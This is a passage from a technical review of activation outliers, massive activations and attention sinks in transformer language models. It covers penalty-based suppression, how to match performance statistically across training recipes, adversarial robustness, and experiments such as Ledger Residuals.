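The fourth power makes extreme values almost impossible. In a model with 768 channels and a text of 1,024 tokens, a value of 3,000 at one token in every layer would add about 12,700 to the loss. A value of 30 in the same place would add only 0.0001, but if the channel had that value at every token, it would add 0.13. The penalty is therefore much larger for an outlier channel than for a massive activation of the same moderate size.

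Liang and colleagues chose this direct method because they consider extreme outliers a mechanical by-product of training. In the supplement to the conference version, *TWEO* (2026), they fed random tokens into Qwen2.5-0.5B. The largest activation averaged 1,622, compared with 1,690 for real text, while a network with random weights had no outliers. This shows that trained weights produce outliers even when the input is random, but the outliers could still be useful as a constant bias, which would also appear with any input.

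The penalty kept the highest activation during training at or below 20 in GPT-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. It also let them train entirely in an 8-bit floating-point format that cannot represent numbers above 448. Standard models collapsed under the same conditions. In 16 bits, the penalty appeared to improve the models:

| GPT-2 model | Standard, perplexity | With TWEO, perplexity |
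|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 20.04 | 18.68 |
| 350 million | 16.77 | 15.18 |
| 774 million | 14.78 | 13.79 |
| 1.6 billion | 13.84 | 12.39 |

An improvement this large calls for caution, because the standard models may have trained badly. At the smallest size, the loss improves by about 0.07, ten times what Qiu and colleagues gained from gated attention. The figures for the two middle sizes appear to come from checkpoints saved before training collapsed, and the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters have no 16-bit baseline. The comparison on five image models is more believable. With the penalty, their accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the baseline, and their peak activations fell from a range of 328–6,402 to a range of 22–38.

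Stronger penalties sometimes hurt performance. Lowering τ to 1 reduced Swin-T's peak activation to 6, but accuracy fell to 80.6%, compared with 81.2% without a penalty. GPT-2 was unaffected. At this setting the penalty also acts on fairly ordinary values, so the drop in accuracy may be unrelated to outliers.

*Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) instead penalizes the kurtosis of each linear layer's outputs, which a network cannot lower by shrinking all its activations equally. The method also quantizes the layers' inputs during training, with learned limits on their range. Limiting the range without quantizing worked poorly at 4 bits, so outlier suppression alone does not explain the method's success.

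TWEO's results seem to contradict the rescaling hypothesis, since its models trained well with a peak below 20, while Qiu and colleagues' models diverged when clipped at 100. The results may differ partly because a penalty lets the weights adjust gradually, whereas clipping overwrites values. TWEO's GPT-2 models also used GELU instead of SwiGLU, and their learning rates were at most 0.0006, about a seventh of the rate in the clipping experiments.

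Another possibility is that TWEO's models still use rescaling. The penalty limits the absolute size of activations, but RMSNorm responds to their relative size, so a network could in principle satisfy the penalty by shrinking its whole residual stream. For example, dividing the earlier vector (3, −1, 2, 40) by 10 gives (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 4), which produces the same RMSNorm output.

The quantization results make it unlikely that this happened on a large scale. Liang and colleagues rounded the 350-million-parameter model to 8 bits with a single scale for each activation tensor. With a peak of 19, the levels are about 0.15 apart, so typical values would round to zero if they were a thousand times smaller than the peak. But perplexity rose only from 15.18 to 16.50, while the standard model's rose from 16.77 to 1,491, so the gap between the largest and typical values must have narrowed considerably.

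Moderate rescaling is still possible under TWEO's penalty. If a vector has 1,024 channels of size 0.5, changing one of them to 19 shrinks the normalized values of the others by about a third. Several such channels, or a large component spread over many, would shrink them more. TWEO is therefore evidence against the idea that training needs activations in the hundreds or thousands, but not against the idea that networks benefit from rescaling. Adding the penalty to the 2-billion-parameter models of Qiu and colleagues, with and without gates, would test the second idea more directly. If the network needs rescaling and has no other way to do it, the penalty should raise the loss more in the models without gates.

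## Checking that performance is really matched

Nearly every recipe described so far is claimed to produce a model that performs as well as a standard one. This matters because if a model became slightly worse without its outliers, that would suggest they were useful. The reported drops in performance are small. Clipping at 1,000, for example, raised the loss by 0.006. A comparison too coarse to detect a difference of that size can't rule out such a drop.

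### Choosing a margin

An experiment can show that two recipes' performance differs by less than some margin, but not that it is exactly equal. A team should choose the margin before it sees the results.

One way to choose the margin within which losses count as matched is to convert loss into compute. Vlassis and colleagues trained AdamW models with 760 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 14 and 30 billion tokens, and reached losses of 2.744 and 2.627, respectively. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rose by a factor of 4.4. At that rate, lowering the loss by 0.005 takes about 6.5% more compute, and lowering it by 0.006 about 8%. For an expensive training run, a margin much wider than 0.005 would ignore a difference in compute that matters.

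Many published figures are too coarse for such a margin. He and colleagues give a perplexity of 13.9 for both their 1.2-billion-parameter models. A value printed as 13.9 can lie anywhere between 13.85 and 13.95, so the two losses could differ by up to

$$\ln\frac{13.95}{13.85} \approx 0.007$$

This is more than clipping increases the loss. The perplexities of 11.4 and 11.2 in the ablation by Park and colleagues differ by about 0.018 in loss, but because they are rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.009 to 0.027. Publishing the loss to four decimal places would avoid this uncertainty.

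The two recipes also need the same data and the same compute, and matching one doesn't guarantee matching the other. For example, GatedNorm lowered loss by 0.006 but came with a slowdown of about 5%. By the conversion above, 5% more compute would lower loss by about 0.004, which is most of the gain. The conversion comes from other models, so this is only a rough guide. Parameter counts matter for the same reason. When an architectural change added or removed parameters, Qiu and colleagues adjusted the width of the feed-forward blocks to keep the total constant.

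Tuning only the new recipe can hide a real loss in performance, while tuning only the standard one can create an apparent loss. Vlassis and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each optimizer at every size up to 760 million parameters, although they tuned the other optimizer settings only at 50 million. Few studies of outliers tune this thoroughly. In their largest runs, He and colleagues did very little tuning, though their settings at least favoured the standard block.

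### How much two runs of the same recipe differ

The random seed determines a model's initial weights and often the order of its training data, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different losses. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) estimates that the final loss has a standard deviation of 0.0027, based on five runs of a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens. Nearly all of this variation came from training rather than from the limited size of the validation set.

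Other estimates range from much smaller to about three times larger. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation was 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model that had only 200 million tokens of training data. Changing only the initial weights, or only the data order, produced almost as much variation as changing both. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives a perplexity of 16.33 ± 0.03 over three seeds for a 135-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. That spread of 0.03 is about 0.002 in loss. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three separately sampled pools of a billion tokens, with many passes over each pool. The standard deviation across pools rose with batch size, from 0.0002 to 0.0032.

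With a standard deviation of 0.0027 per run, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.0038. Two runs of the same recipe would differ by 0.006 or more about one time in nine, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence that clipping worsens performance by 0.006.

Qiu and colleagues' models are much larger than the 50-million-parameter model and trained for longer, so their losses may vary less between runs. But the clipped model had frequent loss spikes, which can make the final loss much less predictable. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports training a 111-million-parameter model five times at each setting. The loss varied very little between runs, except when the learning rate was held constant at its highest value. In that setting, the loss sometimes spiked, and some runs never fully recovered.

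Benchmark scores are less reliable than loss at this scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results from eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, almost the same scale as the OSP ablation. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly with the seed, even when the seed changed only the initial weights. Perplexity on Wikipedia text and scores on HellaSwag were fairly stable.

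Averaging over benchmarks reduces the variation between runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times with different data. Scores on CommonsenseQA ranged from 63.1 to 64.8, but the ten-task average ranged only from 55.5 to 55.7. Complete reruns would probably differ more, since these three runs shared their first 90%. The 0.1-point gap between Adam and OSP after 100 billion tokens could therefore easily be due to chance.

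### Testing for equivalence

A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that two recipes perform equally, though it is often treated as proof. Suppose a team trains each recipe with three seeds, the standard deviation across seeds is 0.0027, and the model without outliers has a loss 0.004 higher on average. The standard error of this difference is 0.0022, and a t-test doesn't find it significant at the 5% level. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.0007 to 0.0087, so the data are compatible both with no increase in loss and with an increase larger than the one from clipping.

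An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The team assumes that the recipes differ by at least the margin and looks for evidence against this. With n seeds per recipe, an average difference D and a standard deviation s, it computes the interval

$$D \pm t\, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where t is the 95th percentile of the t-distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, the recipes count as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. If the question is only whether removing outliers does harm, the upper end alone has to stay below the margin.

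With a margin of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.0027, the number of seeds makes a large difference:

| Seeds per recipe | Half-width of the interval | Largest average difference that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.0032 | 0.0018 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0029 |

With three seeds, two identical recipes would usually fail the test. With one seed per recipe, the team can't estimate the standard deviation at all. Ten seeds per recipe at 100 billion tokens would take 2 trillion tokens in all, the same number that Park and colleagues used for their two long runs. On a fixed budget, running more seeds means shorter runs, and the long runs revealed a gap in benchmark scores that was not visible at 100 billion tokens.

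Pairing the runs can reduce the number of seeds needed. The team gives both recipes the same seeds and data order, and analyses the difference within each pair. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives an example from 3-billion-parameter models, some of which were trained on artificial sequences before any text. Across three seeds, the standard model's benchmark average was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a range of 0.5 points, while the gains from training on artificial sequences first were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7, a range of 0.2. On a separate grammar test, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have given the wrong sign. Pairing may help less when the recipes use different optimizers, because their runs soon have little in common.

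*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) is a good example of how to report results. It compares constraints on a network's weights, with three seeds at each of three sizes. It reports that a stricter constraint failed to help and also gives the largest improvement consistent with the data, which is 0.0046 at 360 million parameters, 0.0023 at 1.3 billion and 0.0025 at 3.1 billion. Against a better-tuned baseline, the figure for 1.3 billion fell to 0.0011. In one configuration, one of the three seeds diverged, which a team with a single run could easily have missed. For outliers, the corresponding figure would be the largest drop in performance that removing them could cause, given the data.

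### How a better recipe can hide a cost

Even precise measurements can miss the harm from removing outliers if the new recipe improves the model in some other way. Suppose a new optimizer prevents outliers, which raises the loss by 0.006, but separately lowers the loss by 0.015. The new model's loss is then 0.009 lower than the old one's, and comparing the two doesn't reveal the 0.006 increase.

These numbers are realistic. In tests by Vlassis and colleagues, Muon's best loss was lower than AdamW's at every size, by 0.063 at 50 million parameters, 0.025 at 760 million and 0.015 at 1.5 billion. The advantage shrinks as models grow, but at 1.5 billion it is still more than twice the increase in loss reported for clipping.

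SOAP raises the same concern, since it lowered both perplexity and kurtosis in most of the comparisons by He and colleagues. Their results contain a partial check. If losing outliers were costly, SOAP should help least where it removes the most:

| Block | Kurtosis, AdamW to SOAP | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 61.4 to 5.1 | 0.040 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 to 16.7 | 0.023 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 to 1.2 | 0.017 |

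With both optimizers at the higher learning rate, SOAP improved loss over AdamW most in the pre-norm model, where kurtosis also fell furthest. This is evidence that reducing outliers does no large hidden harm to performance. It doesn't rule out a small harm, because the pre-norm model also had the worst loss with AdamW and so had the most room to improve.

Architectural changes can also hide a drop in performance. At 320 million parameters, the Outlier Protected block matched the plain standard block, but its loss was about 0.012 higher than that of a standard block with the same QK-normalization. Because the reported losses are rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.019. Whether performance is matched therefore depends on which baseline one considers fair.

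In the OSP ablation, the headline comparison is between Adam and the full recipe, which differ in optimizer as well as outliers. A fairer comparison keeps Muon on both sides, since Muon alone barely lowers kurtosis:

| Comparison | Kurtosis | Change in loss | Change in benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam to full OSP | 1,819 to 0.04 | −0.018 | −0.1 |
| Muon to full OSP | 1,575 to 0.04 | −0.018 | −0.1 |
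| Muon with a single gain to full OSP | 67 to 0.04 | 0.000 | −0.4 |

The first two rows agree because Adam and Muon alone happened to have the same printed scores. Of the two, only the second rules out the possibility that a better optimizer compensated for removing the outliers. The single gain could still have done so, since on its own it improved perplexity from 11.4 to 11.2. The third row rules that out too, because only the embedding projections differ. The printed loss doesn't change there, but rounding could hide a difference of up to 0.009, and most of the outliers had already gone before this change.

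The evidence from the trillion-token runs is weaker on this point, since Park and colleagues trained only Adam and the full OSP recipe for that long. OSP finished 1.5 points behind Adam. The three baseline seeds in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.36 for the difference between two runs. If the OSP benchmarks are similarly noisy, the 1.5-point gap is about four times that and unlikely to be chance. It could come from Muon, the projections or the missing outliers. A trillion-token run with Muon and ordinary outliers would help to separate these explanations.

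### The range tested so far

The table lists the main performance comparisons for recipes that remove or greatly reduce at least one kind of outlier:

| Recipe | Source | Parameters | Training tokens | What the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Protected block | He and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 90 billion | loss |
| Outlier Protected block | He and colleagues | 7 billion | 6 billion | loss |
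| OSP | Park and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1 trillion | 10 benchmarks |
| Dynamic Tanh | Zhu and colleagues | 70 billion | 200 billion | loss, 15 benchmarks |
| Gated attention | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 billion (stated) | perplexity |
| V-scale | Chen and colleagues | 1 billion | 26 billion | perplexity, finding facts in a text, other tasks |
| GatedNorm | Qiu and colleagues | 7.4 billion | 1.2 trillion | 11 benchmarks |
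| GatedNorm | Qiu and colleagues | 24.6 billion | 500 billion | 11 benchmarks |

The largest model in the table is weak evidence about outliers, because outliers under Dynamic Tanh were measured in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The GatedNorm comparisons are the longest and among the largest, but their baselines already had gated attention. Even a trillion tokens is a short training run by current standards. Qwen 2 and SmolLM 2, two of the small open models that Park and colleagues used for comparison, were trained on 7 trillion and 11 trillion tokens.

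The last column consists mostly of loss and short multiple-choice tests. Models with equal loss can still behave differently in other ways. For example, 4-bit rounding affected the Muon and AdamW models of Vlassis and colleagues very differently. Long contexts are a notable gap in the evidence. The OSP models and the 7-billion-parameter Outlier Protected model, for example, were trained on texts of at most 4,096 tokens. If massive activations and attention sinks help a network ignore irrelevant tokens, any harm from removing them could grow with the number of such tokens.

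Researchers should also measure performance and outliers after fine-tuning. Most people use language models only after further training on instructions or conversations, which could enlarge or erase a small performance difference from pretraining. Fine-tuning with Adam might also bring outliers back.

### Massive activations and adversarial robustness

Robustness is a third gap. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) give a reason to check it in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, where they propose that large activations protect a network from small, deliberately harmful changes to its input.

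Their argument starts with ReLU neurons. A neuron with weights w and offset b switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, and the distance from an input x to this boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The input x = (1, −0.5) is 0.2 away from the boundary of a neuron with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, so a small change to x can flip the neuron. If the first channel is 100 instead of 1, the distance is 59.6, and no small change can flip it. When x is far from every neuron's boundary, the network responds linearly to small changes. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large activation guarantees this under certain conditions, including that no neuron has a near-zero weight on the large channel.

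The proof covers fully connected networks without attention or normalization, so it doesn't directly apply to transformers. When all gains are 1, RMSNorm fixes the length of the vector that a block receives, so an outlier can't move that vector arbitrarily far from a boundary. An outlier could still protect the network by shrinking changes in the other channels. In the earlier example, where one channel has a value of 100, a change of 0.1 in an ordinary channel becomes about 0.002 after normalization. This would be a form of outlier-driven rescaling, but the study doesn't test it.

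In Pythia transformers, large activations grew during pretraining as resistance to attack improved. Over the same period, the number of neuron boundaries near each input, called local complexity, fell. Similar patterns appeared in image classifiers and in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare. The attack on the language models slightly altered the token embeddings to try to change the predicted next token. This requires more control than a user normally has, because typing different words can't produce arbitrary small changes in an embedding.

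Fahradyan and colleagues also set the largest activations to zero in trained models, with randomly chosen activations as a control:

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| Small GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Small GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160m | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
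| Pythia-160m | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia-160m | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The fourth column counts every prediction that stays the same, right or wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't automatically lower it. In both models, zeroing the largest activations made predictions much easier to change, while zeroing random ones had little effect. The attack already changed more than 93% of Pythia-160m's predictions with its large activations intact.

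These results show that the trained networks' robustness depends on their large activations, but not that a network trained without them would be less robust. Zeroing the activations also removed much of the networks' ordinary accuracy, as it did in LLaMA2-7B, yet models trained without massive activations can have normal accuracy. They might also have normal robustness, since their other weights develop without outliers. The association during pretraining has a similar weakness, because many properties of a network change as it learns, and any of them could make it more robust.

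Fahradyan and colleagues call the large values in language models "massive activations", but they found them at every token in Pythia and the small GPT, which makes them outlier channels. The study is therefore more relevant to recipes such as OSP and GatedNorm than to changes that remove only massive activations.

### Muon and robust features

In contrast, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* that GPT-2 models trained with Muon had lower perplexity than those trained with Adam on text with typing errors, such as missing or swapped letters. They trained the models on web text and tuned the learning rates separately for each optimizer. With 124 million parameters, average perplexity over three seeds was 37.89 ± 0.16 for Muon and 39.70 ± 0.23 for Adam. With 354 million parameters and a single run each, it was 31.92 for Muon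 and 33.64 for Adam.

Variation between seeds is too small to explain the first difference, but that difference may have little to do with typing errors. The two differences correspond to 0.047 and 0.053 in loss. Vlassis and colleagues found that Muon had a similar advantage on ordinary text, of 0.055 at 125 million parameters and 0.046 at 350 million. The data and architectures differ, but Muon's lead on text with typing errors could reflect a lower loss on all text. The relevant measure is how much the errors raise each model's loss above its loss on clean text.

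Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on three instruction datasets, using Adam in every case. The models pretrained with Muon scored better on all three, but the ranges were wide. On one dataset, perplexity was 8.61 ± 0.78 for the model pretrained with Muon and 8.99 ± 0.93 for the one pretrained with Adam. The fine-tuning results at this size are therefore better evidence that pretraining with Muon does no harm than that it helps.

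Muon's hidden states were also less concentrated in a few directions. Effective rank estimates how many directions the activations use, based on their singular values. In the smaller GPT-2, it averaged 16.0 across layers with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. Rotation can't change singular values, so Muon did more than spread the same large component over more channels. The gap was smaller in the larger model, with 29.7 for Muon and 28.3 for Adam.

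The comparison is between optimizers, and Muon alone does not prevent outliers, so these results do not show that removing outliers makes a model more robust. Typing errors are also a much milder test than an attack designed to find a model's weakest points. The two studies are compatible, since Muon could improve robustness in general even if losing outliers reduced it. In that case, the benefit of a better optimizer would again hide the harm from removing outliers.

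A direct test would train two models with Muon, one with outliers and one without, and attack both in the same way. The size of the attack should be proportional to the size of each model's embeddings. OSP's projections can change the embeddings' scale, so an attack of the same absolute size could be mild for one model and severe for the other.

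## What matched performance proves about outliers

Suppose a model without outliers matches a standard one on loss, long contexts and robustness, with enough seeds to exclude even small differences. Researchers could still disagree about what it proves, because the dispute over whether outliers are artifacts mixes four claims:

| Claim | What a matched model without outliers shows | Experiment that would test the claim further |
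|---|---|---|
| Outliers are inevitable | Refutes the claim for that kind of outlier at that scale | Larger models and longer runs, with measures that rotation does not affect |
| Good performance requires outliers | Refutes the claim for the kinds of performance tested | Suppressing outliers with and without a substitute |
| Outliers do useful work in models that have them | Nothing either way | Deleting them from a trained model, with controls |
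| The optimizer and normalization cause outliers | Supports the claim if the recipe changed only those parts | A factorial design, which tries every combination of the changes |

The claim that outliers are inevitable is the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough. Repeated failure to find a training recipe that avoids them would prove much less, since someone might find one later.

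The claim that good performance requires outliers can mean that every training recipe needs them, or only that a particular recipe does, such as pre-norm with softmax attention and AdamW. An outlier-free model that matches performance using a different recipe refutes only the first version. The match also covers only the abilities that were tested. When Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the four largest activations in a small vision transformer, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. If a model retrained without outliers lacked this robustness, its ordinary accuracy would not show this.

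Retraining a network without outliers can't show whether they were useful in the original, because the new network's weights never adapted to them. Finding out what an outlier does in a network requires intervening in that network.

Causes are harder to establish, because changes to a recipe interact. With Muon as the optimizer, Park and colleagues trained all four combinations of gains and embedding projections, which gave these values of excess kurtosis:

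| | Separate gains | Single gain |
|---|---|---|
| No projections | 1,575 | 67 |
| Projections | 703 | 0.04 |

The single gain lowers kurtosis by 1,508 without the projections and by 703 with them. As a ratio, however, the reduction is larger with the projections, at more than 17,000-fold compared with 24-fold without them. There is therefore no single answer to what share of the outliers the gains cause. Because three runs with Adam are missing, the experiment cannot show how Muon's contribution depends on the other two changes.

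Outliers also have causes besides the optimizer and normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept both fixed in their 7-billion-parameter model and reduced the size of each attention head from 128 dimensions to 8. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 291, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 4.1%, though perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3. Fahradyan and colleagues found large activations in a handwritten-digit recognition network that has residual connections but no attention. When they removed the residual connections, large values still arose in early layers but mostly did not carry through the network.

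### One constant stored in three ways

A toy case shows how an outlier can be both an artifact and functional. A network with 100 channels has to add the constant 5 to one of its outputs at every token. It could store the constant in a single huge channel, spread it over all its channels, or keep it as a learned parameter:

| How the network stores the constant | Largest constant activation | Constant left after zeroing the largest channel |
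|---|---|---|
| One channel holds 100, and the next layer multiplies it by 0.05 | 100 | 0 |
| Each channel holds an extra 10, and the next layer multiplies each by 0.005 | 10 | 4.95 |
| The next layer has a parameter equal to 5 | none | 5 |

All three networks compute the same output, so they have the same loss. Zeroing the largest channel breaks only the network that stores the whole constant in that channel.

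The huge channel is an artifact of how the network was trained, since a network trained differently can perform equally well without it. But where the channel does appear, it is functional, because it supplies a constant that the output needs. Retraining a network without the channel can therefore preserve performance, even though deleting the channel from a trained network reduces it.

All three networks need the constant, even though only the first needs an outlier. Subtracting the extra 10 from every channel of the second network, or setting the third network's parameter to zero, makes that network fail as badly as the first did.

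Equal loss does not show which of the other two forms a retrained network uses, or whether it needs a constant at all. One test is to average the activations over many texts, remove this average, and see whether the loss rises. Another is to give the network a suitable parameter from the start of training. If the huge channel then does not form, it probably serves to store the constant in networks without that parameter. Learned keys and values prevented massive activations in GPT-2, which is evidence of this kind.

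Normalization complicates the deletion test in real networks. An outlier can contribute a constant, shrink the other channels through normalization, or do both. Zeroing it before normalization removes both effects, but zeroing it afterwards removes only the constant. In the earlier vector (1, 1, 1, 100), zeroing the outlier after normalization leaves the other three values at 0.02, while zeroing it before raises them to 1.15. If a model is damaged only by zeroing the outlier before normalization, it depends on the shrinking and not on the constant.

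### Why deletion and retraining disagree about attention sinks

The same contrast appears in real models. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the massive activations of Llama 3 8B to the feed-forward block in its first layer. They removed this block's output for the start-of-text token and changed nothing else. Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in a layer have a sink on that token, but after the change no head in any layer did. The token's vector is usually at least a hundred times as long as the others, but now its length stayed within a factor of two of theirs.

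The deletion also removed what they call compression, meaning that most of the activations' total size lies along very few directions. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the rest. The largest singular value σ₁ of the table of activations then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. If a text has 1,000 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, M is about ten times R. At least 91% of the total squared size then lies along one direction, even if α is zero. An entropy measure of this spread normally fell to 0.02 bits in Llama 3 8B, but stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 after the deletion.

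This is strong evidence that massive activations produce the sinks in Llama 3 8B, although the deletion removed everything the block wrote for that token, not just the few huge values. It doesn't show that sinks need massive activations in general. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model whose largest activation was 92, and 42.0% of its heads still had a sink. The OSP model also has sinks.

The results are consistent because the query and key matrices in Llama 3 8B stay fixed during the deletion. They had learned to detect the first token by the nearly constant vector that massive activations create, so they can't detect it once that vector is gone. In a network trained without massive activations, the query and key matrices can learn to use another cue.

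The softmax and massive activations can both be correct explanations of sinks, although *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* treats them as competing ones. Heads benefit from having somewhere to put spare attention because of the softmax, and in many trained models they use massive activations to locate the token that receives it.

Deleting part of a network can also fail to reveal its function if the network has another way to perform it, so a deletion that does little harm is weak evidence that the deleted part was useless. For example, Pythia-410m and Qwen2-7B build their massive activations in several stages. Removing one stage only partly reduced compression, while removing all of them eliminated it.

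Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that compression is useful in itself. On their account, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers work out the details of the next prediction. In support, they found that simple classifiers did best when trained on activations from layers 25% to 75% of the way through the network, where compression is strongest. If the middle layers of models trained without massive activations work equally well for classification, massive activations are not necessary for that benefit.

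### Testing the artifact and functional readings

Park and colleagues argue that outliers result from the way models are trained and are not inevitable. The OSP model supports this claim for the residual stream at 1.4 billion parameters. The experiments don't test whether outliers serve a useful function in the Adam model. They also leave some doubt about whether OSP matches Adam's performance, because OSP trailed by 1.5 points after a trillion tokens.

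Sun, Canziani and colleagues take a more mixed position than the word "artifact" suggests. They write that a pre-norm model "exploits—but does not strictly require" massive activations to separate high attention scores from low ones. In terms of the toy case, the network uses the huge channel for something it could do another way. Their normalization experiments support this for activations in the thousands.

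They also conclude that suppressing either massive activations or sinks alone does not hurt performance. Suppressing both is a harder test, because one might compensate for the loss of the other. Among their models without gates, only those with heads of 8 or 16 dimensions had sinks in fewer than 10% of heads and no activation above 500. These models had perplexities of 11.3 and 10.8, compared with 10.1 for the standard model. Small heads reduce a model's capacity, so this does not show that losing both raised perplexity. But their only evidence that a model can lose both without hurting performance comes from models with gates, which can take over the function of sinks and massive activations.

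Qiu and colleagues conclude that outliers are "not mere artifacts" and that outlier-driven rescaling is essential for stable training. This is mainly a claim about what outliers do. If it is right, suppressing outliers should do more harm in a model that has no other way to rescale. Their runs with and without gated attention form a small factorial design that tests this prediction:

| Way of limiting outliers | Change in loss without gated attention | Change in loss with gated attention | Difference |
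|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 1,000 | +0.006 | +0.001 | 0.005 |
| Sigmoid in the feed-forward blocks | +0.011 | −0.002 | 0.013 |

Both differences have the predicted sign, but each combines the random variation of four single runs. If each run's loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027, as in the 50-million-parameter models discussed earlier, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 0.0054. The clipping result would then be well within random variation, while the sigmoid result would be about 2.4 standard deviations from zero. Gated attention had also made the outliers smaller before clipping, so the same threshold cut off less.

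Even a clear result here would show only that models need rescaling, not that they need outliers, because the gated model clipped at 10 still reached the standard loss. A model with linear attention and no gates had a lower loss than the standard model (1.933 against 1.964) and a smaller largest activation (510 against 6,000). It kept its outlier channels, so it could still have used them for rescaling. Adding GatedNorm lowered its largest activation to 110 and its loss to 1.929.

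If a substitute for outliers failed, that would not prove that outliers have no function, because a small detail of the design could be responsible. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the sigmoid in GatedNorm with other functions, or removed it, outliers behaved erratically during training. When they made the same changes to a version with a single gate for the whole vector, training diverged.

Separating these claims therefore resolves much of the disagreement. Both sides accept that outliers do something in the networks that have them, and neither side's results show that every good transformer needs outliers. They still disagree about whether a transformer needs what outliers do in some form. Settling this would require training a network with a recipe that prevents outliers and provides no substitute, then checking that the network has not developed a substitute itself.

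### Ledger Residuals

Vemula added a protected stream to a transformer. This tests one explanation of outliers, which is that they arise because a single residual stream has to hold both intermediate computations and the final output.

The architecture, called Ledger Residuals, gives each token two vectors. D is the workspace and starts as the token's embedding. C holds the answer and starts at zero. Each attention or feed-forward block f updates them in three steps:

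$$y = f\big(\text{RMSNorm}(D + \lambda \odot C)\big)$$

$$D \leftarrow D - \beta_e \odot (k^\top D)\,k + \beta_w \odot g(y)$$

$$C \leftarrow C + c\,P(D)$$

The block reads mostly from D, with a small, learned amount of C mixed in. The update to D erases part of D's component along a learned direction k, then writes the block's output. The gates β_e and β_w control how much it erases and writes. The last step applies a learned map P to D and adds the result to C. Blocks can add to C but never erase from it. The gate c is a number between 0 and 1 that starts nearly closed in early layers and more open in later ones.

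The network first predicts from a mixture of C and D, but the share of D falls to zero during training. The maps g and P start as the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. With suitable gate settings, the design reduces to a standard pre-norm transformer, and Vemula confirmed that the two then gave practically the same outputs. The extra parts add about 7% to the parameter count of the smaller model.

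Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters on educational web text, one run per configuration. Besides the standard model and Ledger Residuals, there was a standard model with QK-normalization. At the larger size, another Ledger model had a six times stronger penalty on writing to C. The results for the larger models were:

| Vector measured | Largest channel | Persistence | Fixed-dimension ratio | Start-token concentration |
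|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 828 | 0.92 | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Residual stream with QK-normalization | 550 | 0.50 | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Ledger, C | 22 | 0.58 | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Ledger with stronger penalty, C | 22 | 0.96 | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Ledger, D | 22 | 0.50 | 17.8 | 2.63 |

At 160 million parameters, C had a start-token concentration of 3.04 and a fixed-dimension ratio of 13, compared with 34 in the standard model. The largest channel was again the same in C and D. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did no harm in any configuration, and rounding them to 4 bits raised perplexity by about 1.3% in all. These rounding tests are weak evidence about the practical effect of the outliers, because the activations stayed at full precision.

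Vemula concludes that the network rebuilt its outlier in the protected vector because it relies on the outlier. The experiment is good evidence against the specific explanation it tested, since separating the workspace from the answer did not keep outliers out of the answer. The broader conclusion that the outliers are functional is much less secure.

Ledger Residuals keep most of the design that other researchers blame for outliers. Blocks still normalize their inputs with RMSNorm, another RMSNorm precedes the prediction, and attention still uses a softmax. If these parts make outliers more likely, we would expect outliers in D whether or not the network needs them.

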